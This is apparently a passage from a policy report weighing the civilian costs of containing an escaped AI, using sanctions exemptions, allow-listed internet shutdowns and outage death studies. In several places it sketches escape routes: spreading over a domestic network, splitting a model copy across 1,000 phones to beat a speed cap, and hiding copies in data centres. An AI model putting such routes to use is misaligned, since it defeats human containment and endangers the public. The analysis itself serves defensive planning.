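The case for writing exemptions in advance is the strongest, because the harm from delay is easy to see. Afghans waited more than six months for the broadest US licence while their banking system was failing, and Iraqis waited more than six years for the first food under Oil-for-Food. When the United States announced new sanctions on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, in January 2024, it delayed them for 30 days so that officials could prepare exemptions and explain them to aid groups and businesses. Such a delay also gives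 the target time to prepare, as the Taliban and al-Qaeda did when they moved their money in 1999. If exemptions are drafted before a crisis, officials don't have to choose between giving the target that time and imposing sanctions before the exemptions are ready.

The evidence for making exemptions permanent is moderate. One aid group told Debarre that a 2010 exemption for Somalia had only recently changed how banks and others behaved. If people can take more than a decade to trust an exemption, a 180-day exemption will achieve much less than its wording suggests. Aid groups also said the two-year limit on the al-Qaeda exemption made it harder to plan long projects. But the jump in bank investigations in 2023 happened while Resolution 2664 was in force.

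There is a good argument for broad exemptions, since a hospital needs suppliers, transport and electricity as well as charitable donations. General License 20 covered ordinary businesses that the earlier Afghan licences had left out. Aid groups reported that exemptions in Afghanistan reassured their suppliers, but no study has separated the effect of broader exemptions from the effects of returning aid and the cash shipments.

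Legal protection for banks is supported by the least direct evidence, although it might make the most difference. Resolution 2664 expressly covers the processing of payments, which helps if a bank is sure that the payment qualifies. Debarre suggests that governments go further and offer "safe harbours", which would reduce or remove the penalty for a bank that made an honest mistake. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* (2025) reports that the banks that advised the council also wanted better protection. In the example of the $50 transfer, cutting the expected fine from $100 to $10 would leave the bank $40 to pay for its checks. If the checks cost more than that, the bank would still have a reason to refuse unless somebody paid the difference.

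## Internet shutdowns that spare approved services or users

A sanctions exemption helps only if a bank decides that a payment qualifies. An allow-list of approved services or users leaves less to judgment because network equipment applies it automatically. India, Russia and Iran have all used allow-lists to keep some services running during shutdowns. Afghanistan cut its network in 2025 without one. These shutdowns show what can happen to civilians when officials choose which connections keep working, although none of the governments was trying to stop an AI.

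| Place | Main dates | What the government cut | What it spared | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashmir | From August 2019 | All internet access, and at first mobile calls | From January 2020, 301 listed websites and services at low speed | The regional government's home department |
| Afghanistan | 29 September to 1 October 2025 | The national fibre-optic network, and with it most telephones | No published list | Nobody |
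| Russia | Repeatedly since 2025 | Mobile internet, region by region | More than 900 services by November 2026 | The digital ministry, with the security agencies |
| Iran | June 2025, January 2026, and 28 February to 26 May 2026 | Links to the global internet | Domestic services, some foreign ones, and selected users | Security bodies, with telecom companies checking applicants |

### How a government cuts a network

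One method is to withdraw a country's routes, as Vermeer considered doing for the whole internet. Iran withdrew some of its routes during the protests of November 2019. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iranian address blocks visible to the rest of the world fell from 85 to 55 per cent.

Iran has since relied mainly on a different method. Its internet providers depend on an international gateway run by the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. In 2026 the company left most routes in place but discarded the traffic that arrived. The exception was IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Iran withdrew 98.5 per cent of its IPv6 routes on 8 January, hours before it blocked the remaining traffic, according to *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran’s 2026 Shutdown* (2026) by Filterwatch,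 a group that monitors Iranian internet policy.

A government can also slow connections or block particular kinds of traffic. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour, 2025) describes how Iran did both in mid-2025 with equipment that inspects the contents of traffic. Other governments order operators to switch off mobile data, which can leave home broadband working.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a shutdown has worked. Someone monitoring only the main routes would have concluded that Iran was online throughout 2026. A daily scan for responding machines would have shown their number fall to about one per cent of normal, but it would have overstated the recovery. After each shutdown the count rose to about 3.6 times its old level, because equipment at the gateway was answering scans on behalf of machines that did not exist. Officials who isolated a district to contain an escaped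 AI would need several independent measurements before they trusted the result.

### Why approved websites failed in Kashmir

India cut off the internet in Kashmir on 5 August 2019, when it ended the region's special autonomous status. The foreign minister said there was no way to cut off militants and "keep the internet open for other people". In January 2020 the Supreme Court ordered a review of the blackout and the restoration of essential services. The regional government responded by approving 153 websites and services, and extended the list to 301 on 24 January. Mobile users could reach them only at slow 2G speeds. This limited access followed a blackout of five and a half months, according to DW's *India grants limited internet access for Kashmir* (2020).

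Many of the approved sites would not have worked. Lakshané and Waghre (2020), in *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir*, tested the list and explained the failures. A customer of ICICI Bank, for example, would have had this experience:

1. The customer opens www.icicibank.com. That address is on the list, so the filter lets the page load.
2. The customer presses the login button, which leads to infinity.icicibank.com.
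3. The second address is not on the list, so the filter blocks it.
4. The customer can read the bank's home page but cannot see an account or make a payment.

The filter would have let through the login pages of only two of the 15 banking sites on the list. None of the four email services worked, because the filter would have blocked their login pages too.

Even a page without a login usually loads files from other addresses. A typical mobile page makes about 70 requests, many of them to content delivery networks, companies whose servers store images and other files for thousands of websites. If the filter blocks those servers, pictures disappear, search boxes stop working or the layout breaks. Approving the servers would fix the page but might also let through other websites that use them.

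In *Analysis of whitelisted URLs in Jammu and Kashmir*, Lakshané and Waghre (2020) simulated the restrictions with a browser extension that blocked everything not on the approved list. After removing duplicates and invalid entries, they found that 58 of the 270 remaining sites were usable, 68 were partly usable and 144 were unusable. The usable sites were mostly plain text. The simulation did not cover phone apps or slow connections, so residents could have found even fewer services working.

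The choice of sites was also odd. The order, quoted by The Wire, specified government websites, essential services and online banking. But the list contained seven video services that were useless at 2G speed. It included the British and Canadian versions of Google but not the Indian one, and Amazon and Flipkart but not their competitor Snapdeal. The government did not explain its criteria.

Eight entries named a service without giving an address, so internet providers had to guess what to allow. The order made them responsible for blocking everything else. Like the banks that handled aid to Syria, they presumably had more to fear from allowing something forbidden than from blocking something lawful.

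*Safeguarding Civilian Internet Access During Armed Conflict* (Hutchins, 2020) lists harms that journalists reported from Kashmir. Doctors struggled to consult specialists, pharmacies could not order medicine, and tens of thousands of people moved or travelled to neighbouring areas to get online. The government offered 844 public internet kiosks to a region of about seven million people, or one for every 8,300. The medical disruptions could plausibly have harmed patients, but Hutchins does not count how many missed treatment or died.

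### Two days without a network in Afghanistan

Afghanistan's shutdown was much shorter but cut off more at once. In September 2025 the Taliban government began banning fibre-optic internet in some provinces, saying it wanted to prevent immorality. On 29 September it shut down the fibre network nationwide. Most mobile phones lost service too, because phone companies carry calls and data over the same cables. Service returned after about 48 hours.

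Airlines cancelled flights at Kabul, and banks could not process many payments. United Nations staff relied on radio and a few satellite links while still helping survivors of an earthquake that had killed more than 2,000 people in the east a month earlier. A hospital would have had as much difficulty calling in a surgeon or ordering blood by telephone as by email. These accounts show how quickly services failed, but they do not measure how many patients suffered.

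An allow-list of websites would have done little for the people who lost telephone service. A government that wanted to spare hospitals in a similar shutdown would have to know which cables carried their calls and keep those cables working.

### Whether Russia's list favours certain firms

Russian authorities have often switched off mobile internet since 2025, mainly, they say, to stop Ukrainian drones from using mobile networks to navigate. According to *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026), an article from dekoder, a German site about eastern Europe, the authorities used to block particular websites, but since about 2024 they have increasingly blocked everything they have not approved.

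By November 2026 Russia's digital ministry had approved more than 900 services that stay available when mobile internet is off. They include the state services portal, the national instant payment system, the search company Yandex and the online marketplaces Ozon and Avito, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). The ministry starts with popular Russian sites, adds proposals from federal and regional authorities, and clears the list with the agencies responsible for security.

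Popularity is a reasonable criterion, because approving a widely used shop spares more people than approving an obscure one. But the list probably also favours large Russian firms, even if no official intends it to. Customers who cannot reach a small shop during a shutdown will buy from Ozon, and some may stay there. A new competitor can hardly become popular while its site is unreachable.

Deliberate favouritism would be harder to establish. Researchers would need to know which firms had applied, which the ministry had refused, and whether refused services had as many users as approved ones. The security agencies' role gives officials a chance to reward friendly companies, but does not prove that they have.

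Choosing services by popularity also misses those that few people use but some cannot do without. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, gave the example of platforms that run electric vehicle charging stations, according to Govorit Moskva's *В Минцифры назвали количество включённых в белый список интернет-ресурсов*. A laboratory that tests blood for a few rural clinics would be another example.

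The list may soon have no room for such services. Shadayev said it had almost reached a technical limit set by the operators' networks. Kommersant does not explain the limit, but each service can need many addresses, and filtering equipment has to check traffic against all of them. Even a list three times as long as Kashmir's may be too short to include all the small suppliers that a country's hospitals use.

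### Who stayed online in Iran

Iran prepared for shutdowns by building the National Information Network, a domestic system that can keep banks, government offices and shops connected to one another when the country is cut off from the world. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) reported that the Supreme National Security Council ordered a nationwide blackout on 8 January 2026, during mass protests, leaving about 92 million people without internet and with only limited use of telephones and text messages. The domestic network, which was meant to keep working, was also disrupted, according to *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) by IODA, a project that measures internet outages.

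Iran's authorities began restoring selected services about ten days into the January 2026 shutdown. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) lists banking, shops, government-approved news and "some health and educational platforms" among the approved services. Google Search returned on 18 January, but most of the pages it found would not open. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that traffic had later recovered to only a quarter of its earlier level.

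On 28 February, hours after American and Israeli air strikes began, Iran cut its foreign internet links again and did not restore them for almost three months. Within a week, Human Rights Watch warned in *Iran* (2026) that the shutdown was putting civilians at risk of further harm. Because the country was being bombed, it would be very hard to separate deaths caused by lost communications from deaths caused by the war.

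This time Iran relied much more on exempting people. Some officials, state journalists and allies of the government had "white SIM cards", which give a phone unfiltered access to the global internet. In March, a government spokesperson said access went to those who could "carry the voice of the government further", according to *Iran’s Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026), an analysis from the network monitoring company Kentik. During the January blackout, state-aligned news outlets had posted on Telegram and X without interruption while independent journalists were offline. One channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, came back on the day he condemned the protests.

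This is elite capture of connectivity, and the evidence is unusually good because anyone abroad could see who was still posting. The government said it needed the shutdown to prevent cyberattacks, but the Iranian sociologist Javadi Yeganeh pointed out that the military officials and diplomats who kept full access were more likely targets than ordinary users. An escaped AI would also gain more from compromising a minister's phone than a shopkeeper's.

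A paid service called Internet Pro is a less clear case. Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) reports that applicants needed a business or professional licence and that the telecom company matched their identity to their SIM card. An official said the service was for professionals such as doctors, professors, journalists and programmers. A year's package, including activation, reportedly cost 4.8 million tomans, or between a seventh and a quarter of an average month's wage (Lister and Karimi, *Iran’s two-tier internet access fuels anger and exposes cracks in the regime*). Many workers could have saved that much, so the licence requirement probably excluded more people than the price did.

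The company that first sold Internet Pro belongs to a consortium with close ties to the Revolutionary Guards, whose headquarters reportedly carried out the January blackout. People connected with the shutdown could therefore profit from exceptions to it, as Iraqi officials had profited from relief contracts under the embargo. Internet Pro SIM cards also appeared on the black market, and the head of the judiciary called on prosecutors to act against corrupt access.

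A nurses' union with 300,000 members rejected the privileged access provided by Internet Pro, in solidarity with workers who were still cut off. President Masoud Pezeshkian's office called the restrictions unfair, although the Supreme National Security Council had approved Internet Pro to "preserve businesses during time of crisis" (The Times of Israel, *Iran eases internet curbs for businesses as blackout enters third month*, 2026).

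Madory argues that exemptions can prolong a shutdown, because the people with the most influence no longer need it to end. The UN inquiry into Oil-for-Food found something similar about the embargo on Iraq. In April, Filterwatch wrote that Iran wanted to end public access to the global internet permanently. That forecast was wrong or premature, since the authorities reopened the network on 26 May. But lawmakers have since received a draft bill to restrict access again (RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*).

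### How researchers estimate the economic cost

Most published estimates of the harm from shutdowns are in money. A simple method is to multiply a country's daily output by the share that depends on the internet and by the number of days offline. If a country produces $1 billion a day and five per cent of that depends on the internet, a ten-day shutdown would cost $500 million. But the true loss would be $250 million if customers made half of the missed purchases after service returned. If the share was really ten per cent, the original estimate would double to $1 billion.

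Estimates for Iran differ by about that much. Human Rights Activists in Iran put the loss at about $1.8 billion over two months, or $30 million a day. The fact-checking group FactNameh estimated $40 million a day, according to IODA. One figure quoted for January is 5 trillion tomans a day, or about $60 million at the exchange rate Lister and Karimi use. Some of that difference may come from the conversion, because Iran's currency has been unstable.

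Kashmir's Chamber of Commerce estimated losses of more than $1.4 billion in the first five months of the shutdown, or about $9 million a day. A Deloitte report for Facebook had put the cost of a shutdown in a highly connected country at up to $23 million a day for every 10 million people. For Kashmir's population that would be up to $16 million a day, so the Chamber's figure isn't unreasonable. But the Chamber represents businesses that wanted the shutdown to end, and some shops would have lost customers even with a working connection, because the region was also suffering unrest and mass detentions.

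These totals are not a proxy for harm to health. A cancelled hotel booking can cost more than a missed insulin delivery, and a person too poor to buy much online adds almost nothing to the total. The totals do suggest that exemptions for a minority do not prevent most of the economic damage. According to IODA, Iran's online retail sector collapsed despite Internet Pro, presumably because the shops' customers were still offline.

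### How traffic got around the restrictions

All these governments wanted to make it hard for people to communicate or for drones to navigate, and they could succeed even if some traffic got through. Nobody has tested whether such a shutdown can isolate software that is trying to escape, and the traffic that got through is a reason to doubt that it can.

Some ways around the shutdowns ran through approved services. In August 2026, Russia's digital ministry began acting against sites on its approved list that carried banned content, including advertisements for VPNs, tools that disguise where traffic is going (Meduza, *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites*, 2026). Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* describes how approved users in Iran shared their connections with others until the government cracked down. Other Iranians used smuggled Starlink terminals,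 which connect directly to satellites.

Some Iranian services were never behind the barrier. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 98 per cent of the routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian hosting company, ran through foreign networks. Five of an Iranian video company's 15 address blocks stayed reachable because a British content delivery network carried them. Iran could not block those addresses without disrupting the network's other customers.

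Iran's domestic network would be a larger problem. It spares civilians because Iranian computers can still reach one another, but an AI already running on one of them could use the same connections to keep spreading to the rest. Cutting a country's foreign links would therefore protect only other countries from that AI.

Kashmir's speed limit may be more promising than its list of approved websites. A speed limit does not require officials to know in advance which websites a hospital needs. At 100 kilobits a second, roughly the speed of a 2G connection, copying a 500-gigabyte AI model would take about 15 months, while a nurse could send a short text message in well under a second. But an AI that controlled 1,000 phones could split the file among them and finish in about 11 hours, and copies that had already spread could coordinate by text.

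## Deaths and disruption when shared computing, telephones or power fail

Nobody appears to have counted how many patients died because of the deliberate internet shutdowns in Kashmir, Afghanistan or Iran. Researchers know more about systems that failed by accident or under attack. Hospitals and phone companies had little or no warning of these failures, and they might get just as little if officials had to isolate an escaped AI within hours.

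Officials count a death as caused by an outage if they examine the case and reach that conclusion, as when generator fumes poison a family. Researchers estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, as they did for Iraq. A heart patient who died because the ambulance came 20 minutes late might appear only in the researchers' estimate. Official counts are therefore usually too low. Excess-death estimates include the deaths officials miss, but also some random variation.

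| Failure | How long it lasted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| New York blackout, August 2003 | Up to two days | About 90, measured |
| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016–21 | Patient numbers recovered within three weeks | 13 or 14 per 1,000 patients already in hospital, measured |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Mostly hours, sometimes more than two days | No count |
| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | About ten hours | 8 attributed; 147 or 167 measured in Spain |
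| Optus emergency calls, September 2025 | 14 hours | 2 attributed |
| Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026 | About two days for some services, but some data never came back | No count |

### Hospital computers after a faulty update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed millions of Windows computers. Engineers could not repair them over the internet, so somebody had to go to each machine, which took some organisations days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some large hospitals lost access to patient records and cancelled planned operations.

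*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, about a third, after the faulty CrowdStrike update. The researchers were already monitoring hospitals from outside for signs of cyberattacks, using software that tried to contact their internet-facing machines every few hours. They counted a hospital as disrupted if unusually few machines answered, or if its system for sharing patient records with other software stopped responding. The record-sharing systems normally had about six failures a day but had 128 on the day of the update, which means few of those failures can have been coincidental.

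The researchers then investigated 1,098 services that had stopped responding. They classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and reading ambulance crews' notes. Another 169 supported the hospitals' work in other ways, such as staff scheduling, and 58 served research. The rest were either irrelevant to patients, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Of the services whose recovery the researchers could time, 58 per cent were back within six hours, but 8 per cent took more than 48 hours.

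These figures show how widely a single failure can spread, but not how many patients it hurt. Doctors at a hospital that was unreachable from the internet might still have been able to read records on the internal network, while another hospital might have had crashed computers at every bedside that no outside scan could detect. The study covered only hospitals that used Epic's record software, and it did not count deaths.

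Repairs could be slow after a containment measure too. Revoking every login at a cloud company might take minutes, but if staff then had to visit thousands of machines to restore access, the last hospitals to regain it could still be waiting days after the emergency ended.

### Patients in hospital during a ransomware attack

Ransomware locks an organisation out of its own computers until it pays. The best evidence that losing computers kills hospital patients is *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which combines a database of ransomware attacks with claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. An earlier draft by McGlave and colleagues describes 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

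The researchers studied patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because a hospital under attack sends ambulances elsewhere, so the patients who arrive during an attack differ from those who arrived before it. But patients already in hospital tend to be sicker than people who have recently gone home, because sicker patients stay longer. Their death rate would be higher even without an attack.

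The researchers removed that difference by calculating it at other hospitals too:

effect of attack = (A − B) − (C − D)

A is the death rate among patients who were in an attacked hospital when the attack began, and B is the rate among patients whose stays there ended in the five weeks before it. C and D are the same two rates, for the same dates, at hospitals not under attack. The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients.

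Neprash and colleagues estimate in their appendix that an attack raised the in-hospital death rate among patients already there by 1.27 percentage points compared with similar hospitals elsewhere in the state, and by 1.40 points compared with hospitals that criminals attacked later. About 3.7 per cent of all patients in the comparison died in hospital, so this is a relative increase of 34 to 38 per cent. For every 1,000 patients in hospital when an attack began, about 13 or 14 more would die there, with margins of error running from about 4 to 23.

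The design is strong because criminals choose the date of an attack and the hospital cannot prepare by changing whom it admits. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowered the estimates only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but the first was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

It is less clear how much life the victims lost. The earlier draft found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients may have died a week or two earlier than they otherwise would have, or in hospital instead of at home. But deaths over the longer period are more common to begin with, so an increase of the same size is harder to detect.

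The draft also reports that in the first week of an attack, Medicare revenue from outpatient scans and other imaging fell by 44 per cent, and 26 per cent fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review, collected less obvious failures from published reports and social media. Networked refrigerators stopped working, which limited the supply of blood products. Staff lost track of patients when bed monitors failed, and broken pagers and electronic doors delayed urgent care. A hospital in Dax, France, cancelled operations because it could no longer verify that its instruments were sterile. Social media posts cannot show how common such failures are, but they show that a hospital with electricity and enough doctors can still be unable to treat people.

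When ransomware attacks forced hospitals to turn away emergency patients, neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all of them, and researchers found no detectable increase in deaths among patients already there. This suggests that other hospitals can absorb the patients from one hospital's failure, at least for a few weeks. If officials shut down a cloud service that every hospital in a city used, ambulances could not take patients to an unaffected hospital in the city, so the death rate could be higher than in the ransomware attacks.

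But ransomware often disables a hospital's internal computers as well as its connections. A hospital that kept its records on its own machines might lose much less in a network shutdown than in a ransomware attack.

### The Gulf data centres that lost their backups

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS said the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), this was the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking commercial data centres.

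AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. A company that had copied its data from one zone to another could therefore lose both copies. Customers were responsible for keeping any backup farther away.

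The next day, customers of Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic were without telephone banking, and customers of First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank were without digital services, according to Khan (2026) in *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted*. Inverarity (2026), in *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat*, reported that the taxi and delivery company Careem was also disrupted, and that its chief executive said it had fully recovered after 48 hours.

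Some of these companies had other ways of serving customers. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB, 2026) said its mobile app and call centre were down for about 48 hours, but its branches, cash machines, cards and website kept working. The bank did not name AWS as the cause, though the timing fits. Alaan, a payment firm that did blame AWS, told customers they could not open its apps or submit receipts but could still pay by card. For most people, this would have been an inconvenience, but someone who had to send money to a relative and lived far from a branch would have had more trouble.

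There is less information about medical care. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers warn that hospitals may keep patient records in data centres like these, but they do not identify any hospital that lost its records in the strikes.

Companies that could move or repair their services recovered in two days. In September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones in the Emirates (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Its Bahrain region was still offline. SMEX, a digital rights group, says later attacks damaged that region further, and AWS said the damage there exceeded what its services were designed to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from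 data they could still copy.

Switching off a data centre does not normally destroy the data stored there. But if authorities feared that an escaped AI had hidden copies of itself in the equipment, they might wipe or replace it before reopening the centre, as Gruetzemacher suggests they could in an extreme case. A clinic that kept its only patient records there would then lose them, like the AWS customers who had no distant backup.

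### Emergency calls that did not switch networks

People can die much sooner when emergency calls fail than when banking apps do. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus began a routine firewall upgrade. Its contractor Nokia used the wrong method, which shut down key equipment without redirecting calls, according to RNZ (2025). For the next 14 hours, people in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales had trouble reaching triple zero, the national emergency number. The news agency AAP reported that 455 of their 605 emergency calls failed to connect.

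Optus and Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem. Five people had told an Optus call centre that they could not get through, but it did not pass the warnings on. Staff monitoring the network also saw early alerts but put them down to the upgrade. The same could easily happen in a containment operation, because officials who had just closed part of a network would expect hundreds of alarms and might miss the one that meant ambulances were unreachable.

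If a caller's own network cannot carry an emergency call, an Australian phone is supposed to try another company's network. An independent review by Kerry Schott, which Optus commissioned, found that this often failed during the outage. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, describes one likely reason. A timer determines how long a phone tries to connect before it tries an alternative. Optus had set it to ten seconds, while other Australian companies typically use 150 to 600. Optus chose the short setting because some Google phones could not reconnect to triple zero after a failed call, and it wanted them to retry faster. During the outage, the same setting seems to have made phones less likely to reach another network.

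These calls could therefore get through on other companies' working networks only if the phones detected the failure and switched. A setting meant to fix one fault with emergency calls apparently made another worse, and only a test with many kinds of phone would have been likely to reveal this.

Australia had already strengthened the companies' duty to ensure that other networks could carry emergency calls during an outage, according to DITRDCSA, the government department responsible for communications. The changes were made in April 2025 but took effect on 1 November, about six weeks after these calls failed. One of the methods is "wilting", in which a tower that has lost its connection stops transmitting so that phones look for another. Wilting might not have helped in September, because a tower could appear to be working while only some of its calls were failing.

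Landlines cannot switch to another network when their own fails. During an earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, customers could not call triple zero from landlines, and the outage also affected hospitals, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*.

Manekar and Lahiri (2025), in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*, put the deaths from the 2025 outage at two. Information Age reported that four deaths were initially linked to it. Such counts can change as investigators learn whether a caller could have survived with prompt help. Dividing the two deaths by the 455 failed calls doesn't give a death rate, since one person may have called several times and others may have borrowed a phone or driven to hospital.

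If officials shut down every mobile network in a district, phones could not switch to another company's network, so even a correctly configured phone could not call an ambulance. Most phones in Afghanistan could not be used to call one during the country's two-day shutdown.

### Deaths in the New York blackout of 2003

Power cuts provide better evidence about deaths, because they affect whole cities and many governments record every death by date. On 14 and 15 August 2003, a blackout across the north-eastern United States left New York City without electricity. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites an estimate by Anderson and Bell of about 90 excess deaths in the city, a 28 per cent increase. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable.

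Deaths from accidents rose by 122 per cent and other deaths by 25 per cent. But accidents normally cause only a small share of deaths, so by these figures nearly 80 of the 90 people died of something else. Anderson and Bell suggested several reasons. With lifts and underground trains out of service, frail people had to climb stairs and walk in the August heat. Ambulances took longer to come, and pharmacies closed. These explanations are plausible, but we cannot tell from daily death counts which of them mattered most.

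The risk of death stayed above normal for the rest of the month, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of nursing homes that cites the New York research. If the blackout had only hastened the deaths of people who were about to die, deaths should have fallen below normal soon afterwards. Still, one blackout gives only a day or two of data, so the estimate of 90 could be well above or below the true number.

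### Deaths after the blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost power. About 15 gigawatts of generation, equal to 60 per cent of Spain's demand then, had gone offline within five seconds. Trains, traffic lights, cash machines, telephones and internet access failed across the peninsula, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025). The blackout lasted about ten hours, though some areas had power again by 5 pm and others not until the next morning.

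Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Half involved fires or carbon monoxide, which are risks when people use candles, generators or fuel-burning heaters indoors.

The estimated toll was about 20 times higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that the blackout led to 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day it happened and the two days after, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of them. The number of deaths expected without a blackout was predicted from daily deaths between 2010 and 2024, taking account of temperature, public holidays, COVID-19 and long-term trends.

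An earlier estimate from Spain's mortality monitoring system was similar but less certain. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. The increase was clearest among people aged 65 to 84, not the very old. Both studies suggest that older people were most at risk, but it is uncertain which age group among them faced the greatest risk.

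Konstantinoudis and Riou put the increase at 2.4 per cent. But the monitoring system's figures imply that about 3,500 people would normally have died in Spain over those three days, so 167 additional deaths would be an increase of nearly 5 per cent.

Almost none of the increase appeared on the first day, 28 April. The model estimated only 14 excess deaths in Spain that day, which could easily be chance. Some deaths may have been recorded late. Other people may have missed medicine, oxygen or a nurse's visit and deteriorated overnight. If the second explanation is right, officials who saw few deaths in the first hours of a shutdown could wrongly conclude that it was safe to continue.

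Over the whole week, the estimate falls to 72 excess deaths and its interval includes zero. Many of the victims may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway, or ordinary variation over seven days may hide an effect that lasted only two or three. The data are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show that the 167 people who died would each otherwise have lived for years.

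Portugal had no clear increase in deaths, although it lost power at the same time. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that more centralised long-term care, better backup power or shorter outages may have protected people there, but they lacked the data to test this. They did find 25 excess deaths among Portuguese men under 65, but they examined so many combinations of age, sex and country that one or two such results could arise by chance.

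The sanctions research implied about 280 deaths in a week for a country of 50 million people, slightly more than Spain's population. A ten-hour power cut in Spain may have killed more than half that number in three days, through delayed care and accidents rather than poverty. Multiplying that toll to predict deaths in a longer blackout would be a mistake, because deaths could rise more slowly if the frailest people die first, or faster if hospitals run out of generator fuel or towns run out of clean water.

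### Who is most at risk, and how soon

Place and weather seem to matter as much as the length of the outage. New York's 90 deaths were about 11 per million residents, compared with fewer than four per million in Spain. New York's blackout was longer and came in summer heat, while Spain's came on a mild spring day. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study of a 2019 blackout in Tokyo after a typhoon, when deaths rose by about 11 per cent over three days. Smaller power cuts in New York between 2002 and 2014 were followed by increases in deaths of 2 to 6 per cent over the next one to three days.

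Care homes may remain dangerous for longer. The nursing home study found that, after Hurricane Irma, residents of Florida homes that lost power had 24 per cent higher odds of dying within seven days, and 12 per cent higher odds of dying within 30 days, than residents of homes that kept power. Homes that lost power may also have suffered worse storm damage, so the power loss may not explain all of the difference. But the study compares people who went through the same hurricane, which is not possible with the single-city estimates.

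None of this research identifies an outage length that is safe for everyone. Someone having a heart attack needs a working telephone at once, and a person on a ventilator needs power before the battery runs out. In Spain, the measured increase came within about two days. The ransomware study found deaths among patients already in hospital, so even people with doctors and nurses nearby are at risk when records and equipment fail.

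The most useful backups did not depend on the part that had failed. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's customers could use cards and cash machines when the app was down, and patients turned away by an attacked hospital could go to another. AWS's neighbouring zones failed as backups because the strikes hit two of them together. Optus callers were in range of other networks, but their phones often failed to use them.

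Whether a backup works therefore depends on what has been shut down. A pharmacy's generator will keep its refrigerators cold during a blackout, but will not help it receive prescriptions if the network is closed. Paper records can replace a hospital's computers for a time if staff have printed them and know how to use them. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often underprepared to work on paper, and that doing so makes medical errors more likely.

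### Warning people who depend on electricity

When forecasters expect strong, dry winds, Californian electricity companies sometimes switch off power lines that could start a wildfire. These shutoffs resemble a containment measure more closely than accidental blackouts do, because the company chooses where and when to cut the power and can usually warn people first.

Customers who rely on electrical medical equipment can enrol in a scheme called Medical Baseline. They get cheaper electricity, and the company uses the register to identify who needs additional warnings before a shutoff. Customers have to apply and have a medical professional certify that they qualify, so the scheme misses eligible people who have never heard of it or have not completed the form. Comparing the register with insurers' records of home ventilators, oxygen machines and similar equipment would give a rough estimate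 of how many people it misses.

Someone warned on Monday that the power will go off on Wednesday still needs a charged battery to keep a machine running, or transport to a place with electricity. The response to an escaped AI might not allow even two days' notice. Ambulance crews could still use the register to decide whom to visit first, if they had a copy they could read without the network.

Even if everyone eligible enrolled in a register of medical equipment, it might still leave out many of the people most likely to die. Konstantinoudis and Riou think the deaths of very old women in Spain could reflect disruption to home nursing, outpatient care and care homes. A 90-year-old woman who lives alone on the sixth floor may own no medical device, and so not qualify for the register. She may still depend on the lift, a telephone alarm and a nurse who finds her address on a tablet each morning.

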